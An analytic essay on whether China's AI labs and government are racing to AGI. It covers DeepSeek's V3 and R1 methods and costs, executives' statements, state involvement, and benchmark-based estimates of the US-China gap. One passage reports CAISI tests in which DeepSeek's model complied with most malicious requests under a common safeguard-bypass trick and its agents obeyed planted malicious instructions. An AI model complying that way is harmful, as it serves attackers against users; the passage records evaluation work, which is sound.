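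DeepSeek certainly gives up revenue to pursue AGI. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked record, says that the company puts the vast majority of its resources into research and in 2025 considered shutting down its consumer products. But Liang doesn't sound hurried. His researchers rarely work overtime, and they spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves. He expects the US to stay ahead for now and AGI to arrive gradually, though progress may speed up as AI helps with the research. He seems to want AGI soon without caring very much who gets it first.

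### Alibaba

In a speech at Alibaba's Apsara conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and would be only a step towards artificial superintelligence (transcript in Geopolitechs, *Alibaba CEO*, 2025). He described three stages of AI: learning from what people have written, acting for people by using tools (the present stage, in his view), and improving itself by upgrading its own training and design. A blogger who watched the speech called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence (afraw, *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, 2025).

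The speech was also a sales pitch. Wu predicted that the world might end up with only five or six giant AI clouds, and he clearly meant Alibaba's to be one of them. He also said that to reach superintelligence, AI needs direct access to raw data, such as everything a carmaker records about its vehicles, and storing that data would bring Alibaba business.

Alibaba's engineers seem to have had less compute for research than the speech implied. Less than four months later, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that delivering what the company had promised already took up the vast majority of his team's compute. He was speaking at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). A company racing to AGI would have made more of its customers wait so that it could use more of its compute for research.

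### The start-ups

By early 2025 ChinaTalk had collected similar statements from three start-up founders. Tang Jie of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) wanted to "plan for AGI based on large models" and to lead the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March. At AGI-Next, Yang argued, quoting a conversation with his company's chatbot, that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

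In July 2026 Tang wrote to employees about a "Touch High" plan that puts AGI research ahead of short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), which relays a Chinese report on the letter. The plan's four priorities are long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". "Fully self-training" presumably means that a model would create its own training material and learn from it without human help.

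### AI that improves itself

*China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) explains that many people expect self-improving AI to make an early lead permanent, so statements about it are especially relevant to whether China is racing.

Chinese researchers began to talk about self-improvement much more in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads work on the electronics company Xiaomi's AI model, told senior policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies set out five stages towards self-improvement in a report, "The Last AI Built by Humans" (*Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, CNA, 2026). In November, Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would make human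 oversight harder (*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, Li, 2026).

This was a quick change, at least in what the companies say. At AGI-Next in January, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that Chinese researchers preferred safer problems to ones like continual learning, where nobody knew whether a solution existed. By the summer, both DeepSeek and Z.ai had put such problems near the top of their agendas. They may partly be following the American labs, which had already made self-improvement a priority. Liang and Wu, who have discussed the subject most, don't argue that whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else.

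Yao sounds less urgent than Tang. At a Tencent conference on 5 June 2026, he said that China should have a long-term organisation built around AGI, with basic models, products and frontier research in balance. He added that a smaller model that could match a larger one might be more valuable in China today (财经网, *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径*, 2026). When people complained that Tencent was behind, he called AI a "long-term game" (Deng, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, 2026).

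In November Yao warned that AI would soon reach a critical level in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also make bioweapons and new pandemics more likely. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) also reports Tencent's statement that it had removed hacking abilities from its new model, Hy4. A company in a desperate race would be reluctant to remove abilities for the sake of safety. By contrast, in its half-year filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEXnews, 2026), Z.ai presented its models' high scores at finding and exploiting software flaws as a selling point.

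### The doubters

Other Chinese executives are much less interested in AGI. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is "far from AGI" and that nobody knows how to get there. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who later led an AI institute at Tsinghua University, thinks most Chinese firms work on applications. Chi Zhang, an executive at Alibaba's cloud business, told a conference in Shenzhen that China was only "100 days behind" the US in frontier models but that its greatest strength was applications, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), which Alibaba owns.

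Some of the people building China's frontier models doubt that they will catch up. Lin said at AGI-Next that there was a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that estimate very optimistic. He thought that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. Yao considered the chances "quite high", though he listed chipmaking equipment among the problems China still had to solve.

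Tang said the gap might still be widening, because the Americans keep their best models closed and China's open releases mostly make Chinese labs feel good. He had sounded more confident two days earlier, when Z.ai's shares began trading in Hong Kong. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026, Plans GLM-5 Launch* (2026) describes the letter he released that day, which said the company aimed to become a global leader in large language models within the year. He may have meant both, since a company can aim to lead while its country falls behind, but he clearly tailored his emphasis to his audience.

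An admission of weakness is usually more believable than a boast because it works against the speaker's interests. But the admissions at AGI-Next may also have been requests for help. Tang suggested that the government could help researchers like Lin get more time for original work, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more money and compute for "China's AGI industry".

### What the statements are worth

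Talking about AGI is useful to a company whether or not its leaders believe in it. It attracts researchers, and Liang has said the best people want to work on the hardest problems. It can also attract investors. At an event like the Zhongguancun Forum, talking about AGI shows officials that the company is ambitious for China.

How much a statement reveals therefore depends on when the speaker made it. In early 2024 the venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu still called believers in AGI "delusional". In February 2025, after DeepSeek's releases, he said the company was "almost making me believe in AGI". Liang probably lost potential investors by talking about AGI in 2023, but a founder who says the same thing now may gain some, so Liang's interviews from 2023 and 2024 are better evidence of sincerity than anything he told investors in 2026. The exception is his own contribution of 40% of the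 50 billion yuan, because few people would risk that much on a goal they didn't believe in.

Wu's speech is weaker evidence. He may well believe everything he said, but his company sells cloud services, so he would have had good reason to give the speech even if he didn't.

### Money, products and open models

In 2025, Z.ai had a net loss of 4.72 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million yuan. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) attributes the loss to the cost of developing new models. This spending doesn't prove that Z.ai is racing to AGI, because a model that can work alone for hours is both a step towards AGI and a product that programmers will pay for.

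DeepSeek no longer ignores customers as it once did. In 2024 Waves described it as the only one of China's seven leading AI start-ups to have given up the "want it all" approach of pursuing research and products at once. In 2026, when an investor asked Liang how he would balance AGI research against the demands of shareholders, he replied, "we want it all." He hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year, and he named a coding agent as the most important application. A coding agent would also help DeepSeek's own researchers, so this doesn't show that he has lost interest in AGI.

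The labs regularly release their models' weights, which fits poorly with a race for dominance. A company that expected the first AGI to give its owner control of the future would be foolish to publish its progress. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by being open, because any advantage from secrecy would be temporary, and that openness won the company respect. Lin says Alibaba released one of its early small models because a junior colleague pointed out that many students couldn't afford to experiment with a larger one, and that a small one would help them graduate on time.

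The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November 2026 that Beijing promotes open models to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. They cite the State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees' claim is compatible with what Liang and Lin say, because the state can encourage a practice that companies adopted for their own reasons. But spreading Chinese models abroad is a form of diffusion and doesn't require AGI.

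### How the state touches the labs

The same committees say that China's leading developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Z.ai has particularly close ties to the state, since several state-led funds invested in it in March 2025 and it mainly serves state customers. Companies that depend on government contracts have to build what government offices want, and those offices rarely want AGI.

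DeepSeek is more distant from the government. Liang told investors that the government wouldn't give him "a single cent". ChinaTalk interprets this as an assurance that he would manage their money carefully, and warns against taking it literally because the Party has so much power over a small company. Many government offices connected DeepSeek's R1 to their systems in 2025, but the company earns nothing from organisations that run its free models on their own machines.

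The state could help or hurt the labs most through chips. According to the leaked record, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the larger internet companies. Liang said that those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese chip industry. If Beijing were steering scarce chips towards AGI, DeepSeek, the lab most devoted to AGI, should have been given priority. Huawei may simply have put its biggest customers first, but that too would suggest that Beijing had not told it to do otherwise. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia chips also put the chip industry's interests ahead of the labs'.

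Meetings with leaders show that the government favours a company, but not that the leaders share its goals. In January 2025 Liang attended an official symposium to give his views on government policy, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Within weeks he had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. At Xi's meeting with business leaders, the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. The government's annual work report that spring promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers, but not support for AGI, which Liang may have asked Li for.

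Provincial leaders want much the same. On 8 October 2026 Guangdong's Party secretary, Huang Kunming, visited Tencent and met Yao and the company's chairman, Pony Ma. ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI as Tencent Recruits 28-Year-Old Ex-OpenAI Scientist* (2026) reports that the province wants to use its factories as a testing ground for AI.

The state controls people more tightly than it controls research. The travel limits on founders and senior researchers keep them available if Beijing ever wants them for a national project, but don't restrict what they work on.

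### When a company's goal becomes the state's

So far these dealings fit the conclusion of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

If the state paid a lab to give its customers lower priority, that would be a clear sign of change. For example, it could compensate Alibaba for lost cloud revenue, so that Lin's former complaint about delivery work no longer applied. Other signs would be the state ordering Huawei to supply DeepSeek before anyone else, or a ministry adopting a milestone such as "fully self-training", with a date and a budget.

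Mergers would be harder to interpret. Liang thinks too many Chinese companies are building the same models and expects only three or four to remain in real competition, but he seems to expect the market to bring this about. Beijing might force the labs to merge just to reduce waste, as it has in other industries. To interpret such a merger, we would need to know whether Beijing told the merged lab to build AGI or better software for factories.

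DeepSeek may be the easiest case to watch. Liang told investors that it was ultimately a company and had to survive, perhaps by charging businesses to use its models. If it dropped its plans to go public, stopped looking for customers and kept expanding on state money, its pursuit of AGI would no longer be only Liang's project.

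## What the DeepSeek releases of early 2025 showed

DeepSeek released a general language model, V3, on 26 December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek 2025). By the end of January, many American politicians and investors were treating them as proof that China had caught up in AI. The episode probably did more than any Chinese policy document to persuade Americans that they were in a race.

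### How DeepSeek built V3

V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), whereas an ordinary language model uses all of them. DeepSeek's engineers divided much of V3 into small sub-networks, called experts, and trained a router to choose among them. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, while a shared part of the network processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Since the computing needed for training depends mostly on the parameters in use, DeepSeek got a very large model for roughly the price of a much smaller one.

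The method can go wrong if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction. After each training step, it slightly lowered the router's score for any overloaded expert and raised it for any underused one.

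DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for China after the US export controls of October 2022. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, which American labs were using, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This is a handicap for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, because its experts sit on different chips. Much of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the engineers worked around this limit. They arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit, and they did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process and smaller to store.

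### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of owning a cluster, and the extra training for R1, although many people quoted it as R1's cost. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 2,048 H800s would cost about $60 million, not including networking or a building.

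The $5.6 million figure is what the final training run would cost a team that already knew how to train the model and could rent the chips. People mistakenly compared the cost of this one run with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centres, which can be used for many runs.

A single American model is a better comparison for V3. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", a phrase quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*. V3 was several times cheaper, which is impressive but far short of the ratio in the thousands that the data-centre comparison suggested.

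### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try things and rewarding what works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both R1 and R1-Zero, which is the purer test of reinforcement learning.

The researchers started with a version of V3 that had not yet been trained to behave as a chatbot. They gave it maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a computer could check, and had it write 16 attempts at each. A program compared its final maths answers with the correct ones and ran its code on a set of tests. The model also got some reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

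The researchers then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get 1 point each, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the right attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. The older standard method needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. Using the group average instead makes that network unnecessary.

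Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Late in training, it began to write "wait" far more often, usually before going back over a step. The researchers hadn't shown it examples of any of this behaviour.

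R1-Zero's output was hard to read, though, and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers first trained V3 on a few thousand examples of clear reasoning. They then rewarded the model for keeping to one language and trained it further on ordinary tasks such as writing.

In a revised version of the paper, DeepSeek put the cost of all this at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours on H800s. The sum is small because V3 already contained most of the knowledge R1 needed. The figure leaves out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

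### The reaction

V3's cost had been public for a month before it alarmed investors. DeepSeek launched a phone app on 15 January, and after R1 came out the app reached the top of Apple's App Store. NBC DFW reported that the app's rise had unsettled US markets. On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

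Investors feared that if good models were this cheap to train, AI companies would need fewer chips. The timing suggests that they were reacting more to the app's popularity and to each other than to new information about the cost. They were also wrong about demand for chips. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth over $4 trillion, more than before its shares fell.

People drew conflicting lessons for policy. Trump wanted American companies to build faster and compete to win. Michael Kuiken of the USCC saw the surprise as support for his view that Washington should assume the worst about China's progress. Amodei wanted tighter chip controls because he thought the controls were among the US's best tools for keeping its lead, though he didn't regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding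 up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with less.

V3 is a poor test of the controls, because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Those sales show that the first version of the rules had a large gap. V3's design gives some support to the idea that scarcity encourages ingenuity, since engineers with faster connections between their chips wouldn't have needed all of DeepSeek's workarounds. But scarcity can make engineers more inventive and still leave them worse off than if they had plenty of chips. Liang Wenfeng himself complained about the chip ban in 2024. American labs could also read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods to far more chips.

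### Was it a surprise?

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, traces V3's main idea to a 2020 Google translation system. The French company Mistral had used the idea in a language model a year before V3, and DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. The paper concludes that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough", though it notes that this is easier to see in hindsight.

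*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) argues that V3 "is not a unique breakthrough" because its low training cost fit the existing trend. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold each year. V3 came 9 to 12 months after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet and counted that as another factor of two, so a cost about one-eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 should have cost about $5 million, which is close to DeepSeek's figure.

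Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for a policy that would hurt DeepSeek. Both of his factors are also rough guesses. But he knew what American training runs cost, which few outsiders did, and even if costs were falling only half as fast as he estimated, V3 would have been ahead of the trend by a factor of about two, not a hundred. He also conceded that a Chinese company had, for the first time, been the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

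Amodei's argument is about V3 and doesn't cover R1-Zero. A commenter on LessWrong noted that the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered R1-Zero much more significant than R1, and asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. OpenAI had previewed o1, its own model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in September 2024, but had not explained how it worked. DeepSeek found a method that worked and published it, which was news to almost everyone outside the leading labs. Anyone following DeepSeek had some warning, though, because it had released a preview called R1-Lite on 20 November, two months before R1.

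### Parity, or a lag of months?

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to use from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
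| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was about as good as o1 at maths and programming contests, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It was clearly worse at recalling facts, which depends more on pre-training and therefore on compute.

How far DeepSeek trailed US companies depends on which abilities and dates one compares. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's preview of o1 and one month after the full version, but OpenAI had already announced a much stronger successor, o3, in December. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes Amodei's view that DeepSeek had come close to US models "7-10 months older". The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) quotes an unnamed American AI executive who thought the US lead was closer to three months than to the 18 that some in the industry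 claimed.

Reasoning models were also new in January 2025. Every lab was still getting large gains from small amounts of reinforcement learning, so a company with 512 chips to spare could nearly match a much richer one. Matching the leading labs was likely to become harder as they spent more on reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek may also have depended on American models. The House committee wrote that DeepSeek's model appeared to have been built with stolen American technology. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. It denies deliberately including such text in the final phase of pre-training. On either account, V3 gained something from the existence of a stronger model. R1 is therefore stronger evidence that a Chinese lab could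 follow closely than that it could reach AGI first.

### What CAISI found

The first detailed US government test of DeepSeek's models came eight months after R1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results, and CAISI later published scores for individual tests. The table shows some of these scores as percentages of tasks solved.

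| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

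DeepSeek's V3.1 and GPT-5 both came out in August 2025, so it is fair to compare them. GPT-5 was well ahead at hacking, but the two were almost level on general knowledge, and V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 at maths. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That is accurate for hacking but a clear exaggeration for science and general knowledge.

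R1 really was close to the frontier at answering hard questions, but it was much further behind at doing long tasks on its own, which matters more for AGI. CAISI's score for R1 on the science questions was about the same as DeepSeek's own. On SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, DeepSeek had reported 49.2% and CAISI got 25.4%. CAISI has said that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The set-ups also differed, since DeepSeek led the model through a fixed procedure while CAISI had it work as an agent, choosing its own steps and using tools. DeepSeek had also written that R1 couldn't use tools and had improved little on V3 at software engineering.

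CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less to use on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. Because the comparison covers only the cost of use, it neither confirms nor refutes what DeepSeek said about the cost of training.

DeepSeek's models did much worse than the American models on security. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's official service has an extra filter that reviews suspicious conversations, but downloaded models don't have one unless users add it.

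Giving up safety for speed is one sign of racing. A lab in a hurry might well release a model this easy to misuse, but so might a small company that hadn't thought much about misuse.

### What the later models changed

V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, again came close to American models on DeepSeek's tests and trailed them by more on others. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months. V4 scored 90% on the science questions, almost the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can't train for a test they haven't seen, so the PortBench result is probably the better measure of the gap.

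The evidence better supported DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. V4 was cheaper to use than its closest American equivalent on five of the seven tests that CAISI compared. In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which it said beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests (China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026)). In October it released an update that it said worked faster and produced shorter outputs (Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026)). After V4, it would be sensible to wait for independent tests before believing the comparison with Opus 5.

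Other Chinese companies caught up with DeepSeek. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release in June 2026. Leading models from three companies are much stronger evidence of what China can do than R1 was in January 2025, because R1 alone could have been a lucky result from one unusual company.

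### Did it reveal anything about Beijing?

DeepSeek was a project of the hedge fund High-Flyer and raised no outside money until 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion from Tencent, CATL* (2026). High-Flyer bought its chips when few people in any government were thinking about large language models. Nobody has produced evidence that the Chinese government asked for R1, paid for it or set its schedule.

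DeepSeek also published R1's weights and its training method. A government that was racing to AGI and knew what DeepSeek had would probably have stopped the release. But Beijing may not have known or understood what DeepSeek had in time, so the release is only modest evidence that Beijing wasn't racing.

The state's later actions are more informative. China's national AI investment fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round (China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL*, 2026). The second round, in October 2026, raised nearly $16 billion and brought in some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions (The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists two state-owned phone companies, China Mobile and China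 Telecom, among the investors. The state was buying into a success it hadn't planned. It may now have more influence over DeepSeek, but state investors also seek profit.

China's commerce ministry has since proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the reaction was overblown, because open-source technology would get approval automatically. If the ministry dropped the automatic approval, Beijing would be much closer to treating models like R1 as state secrets.

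### How far one release should move an estimate

R1 is evidence that China's leaders were racing to AGI only to the extent that it was more likely to appear if they were racing than if they were not. A rich hedge-fund manager who wanted AGI and owned thousands of chips could have produced R1 whatever the Politburo wanted. Perhaps R1 was slightly more likely if the leaders were racing, because they might have been quietly helping. If it was 1.2 times as likely, an analyst who thought in December 2024 that there was a 20% chance they were racing should move to 23%. To reach 50%, the analyst would have to think R1 was four times as likely if they were racing, and nothing about DeepSeek's history supports that.

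R1 should have moved estimates of capability much more. A released model proves that its maker can do at least that well. In 2024, people in the industry had estimated that Chinese companies were at least a year or two behind. After R1, it was no longer reasonable to believe in a two-year gap in mathematical reasoning, and it was sensible to put the best Chinese lab less than a year behind. It was still wrong to conclude that the gap had closed, because R1 had succeeded at tasks that suited its method and the American labs had stronger models on the way.

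The analyst should also have become less confident that a lead in AI lasts. Within months, DeepSeek built R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, using a few thousand chips and without knowing exactly how OpenAI had built o1. If AGI is as easy to copy, a US project that built it first might not stay ahead for long. But R1 was far from AGI, so we can't tell from it whether Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would make the leader impossible to catch.

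## How far behind the United States is China?

On broad measures, the best Chinese models of 2026 can do roughly what the best American models could do half a year earlier. Careful estimates range from about six weeks to eleven months, mostly because analysts define the gap differently.

### Turning test scores into months

The gap is usually measured as the time between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the first American model that did as well on the same tests. For example, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. That is a gap of about six months. At hacking, GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap was about four months.

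Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so analysts often estimate the gap as a range. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), places Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, between two OpenAI models. Kimi K3 was slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, and worse than GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March. American labs passed its level between those two releases, which makes the gap 4.4 to 5.3 months.

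The scores are uncertain too. For this estimate, scaling01 used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines many tests on one scale and adjusts for their difficulty. Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. According to Epoch AI, the best models gain about 14 points a year, so that range covers nearly four months of progress.

The gap also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. GLM-5.2 was six months behind when Z.ai released it and seven months behind just before Kimi K3 came out. A report that the gap has suddenly closed or widened may reflect only who released a model last.

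Some of the most quoted figures for the gap are percentages. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so they can make the two countries look almost level even when China is months behind. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 2.8% below Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 160, even though Kimi K3 trailed by about five months.

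### Why the answers differ

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. More than half of that index is agent work and short programming tasks, which Kimi K3 does very well. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites.

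Kimi K3 looked much weaker on other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked for working attacks. The best American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got past step 28.

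Developers can also tune a model to the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that a remarkable number of labs do this as standard practice, many of them buying training data for benchmarks they are behind on. Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because good scores directly affect its share price. Private tests avoid this problem, but they require trust in whoever runs them. A commenter on *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noticed that two of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 did worst against American models were CAISI's own. The commenter thought DeepSeek had probably tuned V4 to public tests, though a less charitable reading was that American models do best on tests that only the US government can run.

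A gap measured from public releases also leaves out the models that American companies hold back. Some version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available to the company's staff from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave it only to selected users, and released Fable 5, a closely related model, to the public on 9 June. A comparison of public models would therefore start counting 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got access. American labs also test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese labs do before release, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of their lead.

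Finally, the gap can be measured by how long China will take to match today's best American model, instead of how long ago America was where China is now. This measure matters more in a race, but it requires a forecast. By scaling01's trend line, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Moonshot's own trend line reaches that level in late December 2026, so it will soon be possible to start testing the forecast.

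### Is the gap closing?

The main estimates from 2026, with Epoch's longer average for comparison, are:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and US models, many tests combined | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, CAISI's set of tests | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January | 4 on average |
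| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, CAISI's set of tests | About 6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The open-weight figure is a fair guide to China, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in the spring and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder, a German technology site, objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index showed the gap holding steady. The gap has narrowed in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2.

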